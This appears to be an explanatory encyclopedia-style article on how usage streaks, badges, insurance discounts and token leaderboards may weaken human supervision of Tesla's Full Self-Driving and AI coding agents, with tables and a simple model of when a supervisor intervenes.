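# Streaks, badges and usage metrics in supervised automation, and their effect on human supervision

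## Supervised automation and the ways its use is counted

In supervised automation, a system does a task while a person remains responsible for watching it and stepping in. Examples include Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and navigates while a driver watches, and AI coding agents, which write and change software for a developer to check. Companies that make or buy these products now often count how much people use them, and some attach rewards to the count, such as streaks, badges, lower prices or places in an office ranking. A supervisor has to be willing to doubt the machine and interrupt it, and critics worry that a score that rises with use, or with leaving the machine alone, might discourage this.

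### A driver and a developer

In 2014 SAE, an engineering standards body, launched its scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the scale, the person in the seat is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals and the car steering. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the driver's duty changes at Level 3. A Level 2 driver supervises continuously and responds at once when the automation fails, while a Level 3 driver may do something else and need only respond when the car signals them to.

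The level of a driving automation system depends on who has to do the watching, so a very capable system can still be Level 2. Tesla's system is easy to mistake for a higher level because it stops at traffic lights, turns across intersections and parks at the destination. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) noted in August that the owners in its title remain responsible for the car on every trip.

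In its owner's manual, Tesla requires drivers using *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* to stay fully attentive and be ready to take over at any moment. Drivers take over by pressing the brake or a button on the steering wheel, or by turning the wheel with some force. An intervention is any act by which a supervisor overrides, stops or corrects the system; in a car, it is also called a takeover. Tesla backs up the attention requirement with driver monitoring, meaning cameras or sensors that check whether the driver is attentive and warn or restrict a driver who is not. A cabin camera checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and that the hands are free. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the drive.

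A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps, while a person approves or reviews its work. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own agent, gives the example of a developer who tells the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. A bigger job may take dozens of such actions.

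The developer chooses how closely to watch the agent. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and each command. A looser mode lets it edit files freely but has it ask before most commands. In the automatic mode, a separate classifier model checks most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the developer gets few requests for approval. Recent versions start terminal sessions in this mode. The developer can still press a key to stop the agent, type a correction while it works, or roll back its edits afterwards.

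The last check is often the review of a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reads before merging it into the shared code. In *Review output from Copilot*, which covers a different agent, GitHub asks for a thorough check at this point. If a project requires approvals, approval from the developer whose review Copilot requests does not count towards them, so another reviewer must also approve the changes.

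The driver watches in real time and may have only moments to respond, while the developer can stop, reread and return later. Some of the developer's errors are also easier to reverse. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it cannot undo its actions on a remote database or a live service. Much of the research on supervising machines concerns people in positions like the driver's, and it applies only partly to code review.

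### Look, notice, decide, act

In both settings, supervision takes four steps. The driver looks at the road, notices that the car is not slowing for a stop sign, decides that a takeover is needed, and brakes. The developer looks through the changed lines, notices that the agent has deleted a check on who may open a customer's record, decides that the deletion is a mistake, and rejects the edit.

Supervision fails if any one step fails. A driver may be reading a message, or may look at the road without noticing a problem. Another may see the problem but wait to find out whether the car will handle it. A driver who decides to brake may do it late or clumsily, which is why Tesla recommends practising takeovers in a place without other road users.

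Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events over time. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, when radar operators had to stare at screens for hours. They call its decline during a watch the vigilance decrement. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. A complacent supervisor has eased off because the system has always worked, whereas someone near the end of a long watch may miss things despite trying hard.

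Whether someone is complacent depends on the system as well as the person. A developer who skims an agent's work on small formatting jobs, where it rarely makes mistakes, may be dividing their attention sensibly. Skimming the agent's changes to payment code is complacent if it gets one in twenty of them wrong.

People can use automation heavily and still supervise it well. A driver, for example, can have the system on for every trip and watch it closely throughout. In a 1997 review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, which is voluntarily switching a system on or off, from misuse, which is overreliance that can lead to monitoring failures.

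The intervention threshold, a measure of how supervisors decide, is how likely harm must seem before they step in. Suppose a car enters a narrow street as a van comes the other way. Two drivers have looked equally hard and noticed the same thing, and both put the chance of harm at one in twenty. The driver whose threshold is one in a hundred brakes, while the one whose threshold is one in five lets the car carry on.

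A driver with a low threshold for taking over will sometimes do so needlessly, and one with a high threshold will sometimes do so too late. Tesla favours a low threshold in its instructions, inviting drivers to override whenever they feel "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what the car is about to do. Supervision can therefore get worse because drivers stop looking, or because they hesitate to act even while watching as closely as ever. A camera trained on the driver's eyes can detect wandering attention but not hesitation.

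### What the counters count

Gamification is the use of game elements such as points, streaks, badges and rankings in something that is not a game. A streak is an unbroken run of days, miles or events that meet some condition, and it resets to zero at the first one that doesn't. People earn a badge by reaching a target and normally keep it. A leaderboard ranks people by score. These elements create different kinds of pressure. People with a long streak have something to lose, while people with a badge usually don't, and the effort needed to stay near the top of a leaderboard depends on how everyone else scores.

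More hangs, though, on what the number measures, and there are three main kinds.

A use counter is a display or score that rises as people use the automation more, measured in days, miles, share of driving or tokens. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process and that providers bill for, so companies often measure AI use by token spend. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes one such counter, a leaderboard that an employee built at Meta. A streak of days on which a driver switched the system on is also a use counter, because braking does not end the streak.

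An intervention-free counter rises while the person leaves the system alone and resets to zero when they intervene. Tesla introduced one in May 2026 that shows drivers their distance without an intervention and their longest streak. In the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), Tesla also tells drivers, "Do not become complacent." According to TeslaOracle's news report *Tesla FSD v14.3.3*, a streak ends when the driver takes the wheel, brakes, or accelerates out of a situation for safety reasons.

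A supervision counter goes up when a person watches, checks or intervenes well. Tesla's cars have a similar counter, but it counts failures to pay attention and penalizes them. A driver who ignores several warnings about inattention gets a "strikeout". Five strikeouts suspend the self-driving features for a week, and a strikeout expires after three and a half days without another. Tesla calls takeovers "expected" and does not count them as strikeouts, but a takeover does reset the intervention-free count to zero.

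Strikeouts measure little beyond whether supervisors are looking. Measuring whether they notice faults and act on them requires knowing when a fault occurred, and real faults are rare and often leave no record. One solution is a planted test event, a known fault or target deliberately shown to a supervisor to measure how often they catch it. A software team could put a harmless bug in one pull request in fifty and count how many reviewers catch, but doing the equivalent with a moving car is much harder.

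A counter's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Tesla's *Safety Score* runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number is supposed to indicate safer driving, but version 3.0 automatically gives a score of 100 to every mile driven with the self-driving system on. A driver whose manual miles score 80 can therefore raise the overall score by using the system for more miles, without supervising it any better.

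Anthropic's dashboard for companies that use Claude Code has a similar ambiguity. It mostly shows use counters, including lines of code accepted and a leaderboard of the top ten users. But it also shows the share of the agent's suggested edits that developers accept, which falls whenever a developer rejects one. Unlike a streak, this rate does not drop to zero after one rejection, and Anthropic presents it as a usage statistic for managers. Still, a manager who treated a high rate as a target would be rating developers lower for intervening.

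An invented example shows how much the three kinds can differ. Two drivers cover the same 40 miles, and at mile 10 each car steers too close to roadworks. One driver brakes, drives a mile by hand and switches the system back on. The other is reading a message, and the car narrowly misses the roadworks. Two developers each receive the same 20 edits from a coding agent, and the twelfth edit deletes a security check. One developer rejects that edit and accepts the other 19, while the second developer accepts all 20.

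| | Use counter | Intervention-free counter at the end | Supervision counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who brakes | 39 miles | 29 miles | 1 of 1 hazards caught |
| Driver who is reading | 40 miles | 40 miles | 0 of 1 hazards caught |
| Developer who rejects the bad edit | 19 edits accepted | 8 edits in a row | 1 of 1 faults caught |
| Developer who accepts everything | 20 edits accepted | 20 edits in a row | 0 of 1 faults caught |

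The careless supervisor scores slightly higher on use and much higher on the intervention-free count. Without the roadworks, an attentive driver and a daydreaming one would both have scored 40 on each measure, and a count of hazards caught would have been zero for both. A long intervention-free run may mean that the system drove well or that the person was slow to interrupt it, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

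### Four views and what divides them

Some argue that rewards for use weaken supervision, especially when an intervention wipes out the reward. Chuck Cook, an experienced tester of Tesla's system quoted by TeslaOracle, wrote that the new display "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". Those who want to encourage use reply that supervised automation is safe and useful, and Tesla maintains that its cars are clearly safer with it than under manual driving. Others think that attention fades with or without a counter, because a system that nearly always works gives its supervisor so little to do. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent*, Fred Lambert, who has tested Tesla's driver assistance for a decade, describes this happening to him, though he also blames the company's marketing. Others propose that products keep the rewards but attach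 them to attention instead of use.

Many people may ignore a streak or a ranking, in which case the counters do little good or harm. If people respond by using the automation more, the heavier use may make them less attentive, or attention may decline just as much in anyone who supervises a reliable machine. In the second case, the cause is automation in general, and removing the counter would change little. Researchers would need to test hesitation separately, by comparing how long the same driver waits to brake with 900 unbroken miles on the display and with none.

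Tesla's position depends on whether driving supervised by ordinary owners is safer than manual driving, and by enough to outweigh the lapses that rewards might cause. The proposal to reward attention depends on whether a product can detect good supervision, even when people have a reason to look attentive for the camera.

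## Driving streaks, insurance discounts and AI usage leaderboards

The effect a reward could have on supervision depends partly on what the supervisor loses by stepping in. In the schemes that Tesla and several large software companies ran in 2025 and 2026, that loss ranged from nothing to a streak that took months to build.

### From day streaks to confetti

Tesla first gave owners plain usage statistics in 2025, when version 14.2 of its self-driving software added a panel comparing the miles the system drove with the miles they drove by hand. A fuller Self-Driving app followed on 15 April 2026. In the release notes, which appear in Tessie's *Version 2026.14* (2026), Tesla invited owners to subscribe with a single tap, learn how to use the system and view "ongoing stats". The stats included a bar chart of use and a streak of consecutive days the owner had used the system, according to a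 TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. The app worked only on cars with Hardware 4, the computer that Tesla began fitting in January 2023.

In June, Tom Blomfield, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted a screenshot showing a 13-day streak and 96% use. Electrek (2026) reported that he rarely intervened except for a tricky manoeuvre at his garage. Since braking does not end a day streak, his streak would still have been 13 days if he had intervened on every trip.

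Around 17 May, FSD version 14.3.3 added the count of miles without an intervention. Drivers can see the count on the car's main screen as they drive, and their longest streak in the Self-Driving app. Within five days, Omar Qazi, a Tesla influencer who posts as Whole Mars Catalog, had announced a first thousand intervention-free miles on the new version. *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats* (2026), published by the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, presented his post as proof that the numbers could motivate drivers.

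In June Tesla added on-screen celebrations for mileage streaks. David Moss, an owner from Washington State, had already driven 8,767 miles without an intervention. As he backed out of his driveway, badges for 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles appeared one after another, each with the words "Streak Reached" and purple and pink confetti. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* suggested that Tesla was awarding badges for thresholds drivers had passed earlier. By July older cars running a version called v14 Lite also showed the confetti, and iPhone in Canada's *Tesla 2026 Summer Update Revealed, FSD 14 Lite Hits Canada* (2026) noted a celebration at 100 miles.

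Tesla's summer 2026 update made streaks and monthly mileage easier for owners to share by moving them into the phone app (Electrek, *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update*, 2026).

Tesla announced no change to the mileage count between then and late October. Its notes for version 14.3.8, dated 26 August and reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), still listed the count and a menu for drivers to record why they took over. They also listed more sensitive driver monitoring with better gaze tracking, an improvement that in May Tesla had still described as forthcoming. Tesla thus tightened its check on attention while keeping the streaks. Version 14.3.13 came out on 24 October with the "same release notes", according to a post by the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026).

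A build that Tesla released in July returned some cars to version 14.2 and temporarily turned off their streaks. Basenor's *Tesla Update 2026.20.200.1* advised owners not to install it and, if they valued their streak, to take a screenshot of the count first. A shop's blog is weak evidence about owners in general, but the shop evidently expected some readers to delay a software update partly to preserve their streak count.

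### Which takeovers end a streak

In its release notes, Tesla promises drivers a distance "without an intervention" and does not define the term. Commentators have described several rules:

- TeslaOracle lists taking the wheel, braking, and accelerating to escape a dangerous situation.
- Merritt wrote that the count returns to zero "when you disengage".
- Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026) lists braking, wrenching the wheel and cancelling navigation.
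- Qazi, whom Basenor quotes, says that only takeovers made while the system is driving count.

All of these accounts are compatible with the rule that a driver who takes over by braking or steering loses the streak. It is unclear whether pressing the accelerator or cancelling navigation also ends it. None of the accounts mentions an exemption for emergencies, and SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* states that grabbing the wheel in an emergency ends the streak.

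Qazi's version would also explain conflicting remarks about parking. Drivers keep the streak if they switch the system on only after leaving the garage, or park by hand once it is off, but lose it if they take the wheel because the car is heading for the wrong space. An owner in Basenor's *FSD Parking Memory* calls parking "by far the #1 reason" he hears for broken streaks, because the car picks an open space rather than the one the driver wants. Tesla North reported that security gates and narrow drive-throughs also cause resets.

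Many streaks therefore end for reasons unrelated to danger. A driver may never pass 50 miles because there is a gate at the end of the street, while an equally careful driver without one can go further. In June Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that future versions would remember where an owner likes to park, which should prevent some of these resets. As harmless resets become rarer, a larger share of resets will come from takeovers that matter.

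### The drivers with the longest streaks

Owners were counting miles without intervention before Tesla began counting for them. Qazi runs the FSD Database, a community tracker that uses data from the car to record disengagements to a tenth of a mile. In December 2025 Moss, who sells lidar scanning equipment, used it to log 10,000 consecutive miles without intervention. Days later he travelled 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in 68 hours. His streak ended at 12,961 miles in January, when snow and bitter cold in rural Wisconsin made him take over.

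Tesla then used the streak for publicity. It invited Moss to its Texas factory to make a video about the trip, according to Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US* (2026). Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presented the drive as proof of the system's "reliability, capability and ease". The company published it on 25 March, nearly two months before it put a live count on the screen.

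Moss started again and went further than before. In late May he made a 3,760-mile trip across Canada with two companions. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, publicly congratulated him. He passed 10,000 miles on the car's counter in June and 20,000 in late July. When he reached 25,000 in August, the car displayed another celebration, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026).

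Moss says he wanted to show what the software can do, not to set a record for its own sake. SlashGear reported that he sat through some clumsy driving to get that far, including massive potholes and wrong turns in parking lots. Another driver might have steered around the potholes, which would have reset the streak to zero.

The counter does not explain all of this. Moss finished his first long streak before the counter existed, so he already had his own reasons to avoid interventions. He also thanked three co-drivers when he reached 20,000 miles, so the total does not describe any one person's supervision. His case shows how far an enthusiast will go, but an ordinary commuter may never look at the number.

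### A question after every takeover

Since 2023, drivers have been able to send Tesla a voice message explaining why they took over from Full Self-Driving. In late April 2026, with version 14.3.2, Tesla began requiring an explanation. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* describes a menu that used to vanish after a few seconds and now stays until the driver selects "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. The menu has no dismiss button.

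Tesla went through three designs in quick succession. The first offered "Other" as a choice, which Tesla replaced with "Navigation" after owners complained that they couldn't report a bad route. The third was smaller and no longer covered the navigation, climate and drive selection controls. Drivers also found that they could clear the screen by pressing the microphone button on the steering wheel twice, which sends an empty recording.

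The menu doesn't count anything, but it adds a small chore to every intervention, just after the driver has taken control and may need to focus fully on the road. Some owners told Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, that they tap any option to dismiss it, which makes the data Tesla wants unreliable.

If drivers answered accurately, Tesla could distinguish a takeover to reach a preferred parking space from one that prevented a crash. It could then leave a streak intact after a "Critical" takeover, but drivers would soon learn that pressing "Critical" saved their streak and might press it after other takeovers too.

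### Cheaper insurance for more automated miles

Tesla also sells car insurance, where the reward is a lower premium. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* describes two schemes, whose availability varies by state. Under the simpler one, Tesla divides the miles a customer drove with the system in the past 30 days by the customer's total miles. A higher share earns a larger discount on the next month's premium, up to 10% on certain coverages.

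The other scheme works through the Safety Score, in which Tesla combines a customer's manual score with the automatic 100 for miles on the system:

*Overall score = share of miles on the system × 100 + share of miles by hand × manual score*

A driver with a manual score of 80 gets 90 by using the system for half of all miles and 98 by using it for 90% of them. Each extra ten percentage points of use adds two points for this driver, four for a driver with a manual score of 60, and none for a driver with a manual score of 100. The drivers Tesla rates worst therefore have the most incentive to use the system. That makes sense if the system drives better than they do, but they also have to supervise it.

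An intervention costs the driver almost nothing under either scheme. Suppose a customer drives 1,000 miles in a month, takes control 20 times, and drives one mile by hand each time. The share of miles on the system falls from 100% to 98%. Tesla does not specify how it scales the discount, but if the discount is proportional to that share, the customer gets 9.8% off instead of 10%. Tesla also leaves the first five seconds after a disengagement out of the manual score, so a driver who brakes hard in that time to avoid a collision is not penalized.

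Inattention also lowers the manual score very little. The score includes a penalty for a forced disengagement, which Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines as the system shutting off for the rest of a trip after three warnings to the driver. In the current formula, a forced disengagement multiplies the predicted collision rate by about 1.18. In an earlier version, Tesla entered this factor as a yes or no. If it still does, a driver who normally scores 80 drops to about 73 on the day of a forced disengagement.

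That drop then shrinks in two steps. Tesla averages the daily scores over up to 30 days, weighting them by manual miles, so if manual mileage is the same every day, the monthly score falls by 0.23 points. Tesla then counts this manual score only for the share of miles driven by hand. For someone who uses the system 90% of the time, the overall score falls from 98.00 to about 97.98. Raising use from 80% to 90% would have added two points. So the more a customer uses the system, the less a failure to watch it lowers the insurance score.

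Tesla punishes inattention more heavily through the strikeouts described earlier, which take the system away from the driver. The penalty was harsher during the public beta, when drivers with three strikes lost self-driving on city streets until Tesla chose to reset their record, according to the website Not a Tesla App.

### What Tesla gains from more use

Tesla stopped selling the system as a one-time purchase on 14 February 2026. New customers in the United States pay $99 a month and can cancel at any time, so Tesla's income from them now depends on keeping them subscribed. A day streak gives a subscriber one more thing to lose by cancelling. Tesla has not published figures on whether streaks keep people subscribed.

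Musk also has a personal stake, because the full payout of his 2025 pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, requires 10 million active FSD subscriptions by 2035, among other goals. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*, reported that Tesla's count under the package's definition rose from 1.10 million at the end of 2025 to 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026. The latest quarter added 260,000, and at that pace Tesla would reach 10 million in about eight years, shortly before the deadline.

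The definition includes people who bought the system outright, some of them years ago, as long as their car remains active. Tesla does not publish the number who pay monthly. In the spring, Electrek put annual subscription revenue at $546 million, equivalent to about 460,000 people paying $99 a month. That was a little over a third of the 1.28 million subscriptions Tesla reported for the first quarter. Owners who paid in full count towards Musk's target even if they never switch the system on, so encouraging daily use matters mainly for monthly customers.

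Tesla's engineers also improve the system by studying how owners' cars behave, and takeovers show them where it went wrong. The menu collects information about these takeovers, but the streak gives drivers a reason to take over less often. If a driver sits through a bad manoeuvre to protect a streak, Tesla also loses the report.

### Leaderboards and minimum spends at work

In software companies, the person who supervises the agent is usually an employee, and the employer tracks usage. In 2025, Shopify, the online-store company, built what may have been the first ranking of staff by token use. Other companies had followed by early 2026, including Meta, whose leaderboard became the best known.

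A Meta employee set up the board on the company's intranet and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250. Gergely's *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, quotes The Information's report that users could become a "Session Immortal" or a "Token Legend". The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* mentions other titles, including "Model Connoisseur" and "Cache Wizard".

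Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each on average. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Gergely calculated that the month's tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and guessed that Meta, with a discount, might have paid more than $100 million. Meta took the leaderboard down after the press coverage, and Gergely confirmed its removal one day after The Information published the numbers.

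A long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely that the company may not have worried much about waste at first, because more use produces more records of people working with AI, and Meta could train its next coding model on them. This is one employee's suspicion, but the motive would resemble Tesla's interest in the miles its owners drive.

Microsoft has had a dashboard of its heaviest token users since January 2026. Some of its most senior engineers appeared in the top five, although that group had generally written little code, and vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings made the top 20. The company also tracks what percentage of code AI writes. An engineer there told Gergely that the aim was to avoid being seen as someone who uses too little AI, rather than to win. A ranking can therefore put pressure even on people who neither expect nor want to reach the top.

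Salesforce went further and set a minimum it expected employees to spend on AI coding tools. At one point this was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. A small program on employees' Macs showed their spending beside the minimum and updated every 15 minutes. Employees could look up what any colleague had spent. Salesforce also set monthly limits of $250 for Claude Code and $170 for Cursor, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments removed them.

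Amazon also tracked its employees' token use, but stopped after staff gave AI useless tasks. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and in June it capped employees' AI spending at $1,500 a month.

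Shopify kept its AI usage leaderboard but renamed it a "usage dashboard" to stop people competing over it. The company cuts off an employee's access if their spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore access after checking whether an agent has run out of control. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, talks to the biggest spenders about what they are building. The cutoff and these conversations prompt a person to look at what an agent is doing, which a ranking alone does not do.

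AI suppliers benefit from usage leaderboards because most of them charge by the token. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Some suppliers build leaderboards into their products. Anthropic's Claude Code dashboard, for example, lists the top users.

Unlike Tesla's mileage count, token leaderboards do not penalize intervention. A developer who rejects an agent's edit and asks for a better one uses more tokens and so rises in the ranking, although fixing the mistake by hand uses none. The leaderboards give no credit for the checking that should come before any correction, because reading the agent's work carefully uses no tokens. That reading also takes time in which the developer could have started another task.

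### Which kind of counter each one is

No scheme here gives a supervisor points for catching a fault. The nearest thing is Tesla's strikeout record.

| Feature | Kind of counter | Effect of stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's streak of days | Use | None, if the driver uses the system that day |
| Tesla's live mileage count | Intervention-free | Returns to zero |
| Tesla's confetti badges | Intervention-free | Progress to the next badge returns to zero |
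| Tesla's takeover menu | Not a counter | Driver must give a reason |
| Tesla's insurance discount | Use | Shrinks slightly with miles driven by hand |
| Tesla's overall Safety Score | Use, with a small penalty for inattention | Usually falls slightly with miles driven by hand |
| Tesla's strikeouts | Supervision (lapses only) | None |
| Token rankings at Meta, Microsoft and Shopify | Use | None, or a rise if the agent redoes the work |
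| Salesforce's minimum spend | Use | None, or a rise if the agent redoes the work |
| Claude Code's list of top users | Use | No reset |
| Claude Code's acceptance rate | Use statistic that penalizes rejections | Falls slightly with each rejected edit |

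## The case that usage rewards weaken supervision

Chuck Cook warned about the live mileage count within hours of it reaching its first cars in May 2026. In a post that TeslaOracle reproduced, he wrote that the count "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". He added that keeping a streak going "is not important" and implored other owners not to make a bad decision because of the display. He worried that an owner who is watching properly would see the car do something doubtful and hold off intervening to preserve the number. He was not asking anyone to give up the system. Iqtidar Ali, who wrote the TeslaOracle article, agreed that drivers would probably intervene less and flagged the exchange to Tesla's AI team.

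A month earlier, Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* criticized the streak of days because owners may switch the system on "even in situations where they really shouldn't". Its only support is a comparison with Snapchat, the messaging app, whose remaining users supposedly mention their streaks before anything else. In his Electrek article on complacency, Fred Lambert objects to the publicity around the numbers, accusing Tesla of posting "zero intervention" streaks while loosening its driver monitoring.

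Vehicle safety specialists have made similar arguments about related features. In 2021 Tesla used an early version of its Safety Score to decide which owners could join the public test of Full Self-Driving, and hard braking lowered the score. Kelly Funkhouser, who ran automated-vehicle testing at the magazine Consumer Reports, found that her team kept exceeding the hard-braking limit in its own Model Y. The magazine warned that drivers might cheat to keep a high score, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving*. Funkhouser wanted Tesla to use what the car's cameras detect, as autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving* reported.

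Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* traced the problem with the 2021 score to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The same objection applies to counting miles without an intervention, because a driver can raise the count by tolerating worse driving from the system. But the 2021 score graded people driving by hand, so it is a precedent for streaks rather than evidence about them.

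### Three routes to harm

These critics describe different mechanisms, and a driver may be subject to one without the others.

Cook is concerned that reluctance to break a streak can make even an alert driver wait for a stronger reason to intervene. This concern applies to the live mileage count and its badges but hardly to the streak of days.

Rewards may also lead people to spend more hours watching a car that needs no help. Lambert puts the distance between critical interventions at a couple of thousand miles, or 30 to 40 hours of driving, which is about a working week for a full-time driver. TechSpot profiled a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, Rohullah Hashimi, who estimates that he relies on the system 95% of the time. His Uber score acts as a reward for using it. Uber grades drivers on braking and acceleration, among other things, and his score rose from 70% to 98% when the Tesla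 took over the driving.

At Lambert's rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the system on for half of them will meet about three critical moments a year. If a streak or a discount raises use to 95%, they will meet nearly six. That gives them almost twice as many chances to miss one even if their attention does not slip, and it may well slip. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety non-profit, argues that drivers supervise worse as a system appears more capable, and that driver monitoring can reduce the effect but not remove it. In June ETSC (2026) asked European transport ministers how anyone had shown that over-reliance stays under control "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". Both arguments apply to anyone who uses such a system heavily, whether because of a streak or because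 they like the product, though neither is about counters. The added use also replaces manual driving, which has its own crashes, so more missed moments would not necessarily make the roads more dangerous.

The last way usage rewards can weaken supervision is by implying that intervening is a failure. When Tesla publicized David Moss's drive across the United States, it credited his car with handling every road sign, turn and charging stop, and reported "zero interventions". Enthusiasts speak the same way. In January 2026, Alex Roy, an investor and long-distance driver, rode with a small team from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla that drove itself. The system disengaged once in 3,081 miles, when Roy accidentally touched the wheel. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that Roy described this as his own fault. The team still called the trip a zero-intervention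 run. Tesla North called Moss's 8,767 miles an "unsupervised driving streak", although he was supposed to be supervising throughout.

A driver who picks up this attitude may hesitate to take over even with a count of zero, because a takeover feels like admitting that something went wrong. Tesla's own instructions call takeovers "expected", so owners get conflicting messages from the manual and the confetti.

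Researchers could tell these mechanisms apart. A driver protecting a streak should brake later 900 miles into the streak than on the day after a reset. Lapses caused by long hours should increase with time spent watching, regardless of what the screen shows. If drivers see a takeover as a failure, hiding the count would have little effect, at least at first.

### The price of a takeover

Cook's worry can take the form of a simple decision. Let *p* be the chance of a crash, as the driver perceives it, if the driver does nothing. Let *L* be the cost of that crash, *c* the effort of taking over, and *s* the value the driver places on the streak. Assume for simplicity that a takeover always prevents the crash. Doing nothing then costs *pL* on average, while taking over costs *c + s* for certain. The driver takes over when

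*pL > c + s*

and the intervention threshold is therefore

*p = (c + s) / L*

In this illustration, *c* is 1 and *L* is 100,000, so a crash is as bad as the bother of 100,000 takeovers. A driver who cares nothing for streaks has an *s* of 0 and takes over whenever the chance of a crash seems higher than 1 in 100,000. For a driver who values the streak at 9, the threshold is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. That is ten times as high, even though 9 is tiny compared with the harm of a crash. The threshold rises so much because the streak's value is added to the effort of pressing a brake pedal, which is so small that even a mild attachment to the streak can outweigh it.

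A crash would presumably also end the streak, which gives the driver another reason to act. But counting that loss lowers the threshold only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,001.

The value of *s* probably grows with mileage. Suppose each 100 miles adds one unit, and Tesla's compulsory takeover menu doubles the effort from 1 to 2.

| Streak | Menu | *c* | *s* | Driver takes over above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
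| None | No | 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| None | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 900 miles | No | 1 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 900 miles | Yes | 2 | 9 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 5,000 miles | No | 1 | 50 | about 1 in 2,000 |

On these figures, the menu most affects drivers who ignore their streaks. It doubles their threshold but barely changes that of a driver with a 900-mile streak to lose. Drivers can avoid most of the effort the menu adds by using the microphone-button shortcut that Electrek described.

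A real driver's attachment to a streak is unlikely to rise in a straight line with its length. If a badge is due at 1,000 miles, the streak may matter a lot at 980 miles and less at 1,020, and a driver far short of an old record may not mind starting again. But a longer streak takes longer to replace. At 12,000 miles a year, a driver needs about four weeks to rebuild a 900-mile streak and five months to rebuild a 5,000-mile one.

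The model also limits what Cook's side can claim. A driver with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 lets the car carry on only when the expected loss is below 10 units. By the driver's own estimate, no single decision of this kind does much damage, and the driver keeps something they value, so the streak can do serious harm only if that estimate is wrong.

Drivers may underestimate *L* by counting only the part of a crash's harm that falls on them. Lambert makes this point about bystanders, writing that "the person they hit didn't sign up for Tesla's beta test". If a driver's figure for *L* covers half of the total harm, the threshold is twice as high as it should be, even without a streak.

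The driver can also be wrong about *p*, and a streak may both contribute to that error and make the driver less willing to take over. A display reading 900 miles is evidence that the car usually copes, and it is also something to lose. Suppose the true chance of a crash at an awkward merge is 1 in 2,000, but a driver reassured by those 900 miles puts it at 1 in 20,000. With no streak to protect, the driver would still take over, because that estimate is above the threshold of 1 in 100,000. With the streak, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, so the driver does not take over. The expected loss is then 50 units, five times what the driver would have given up by braking.

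### Developers ranked by volume

The same reasoning applies to code with slightly different definitions. Let *p* be the chance that a coding agent's edit hides a serious fault, *L* the developer's loss from such a fault, and *c* the effort of reading the edit properly. The reward, *s*, is the pay or rank the developer gives up by spending time on that reading.

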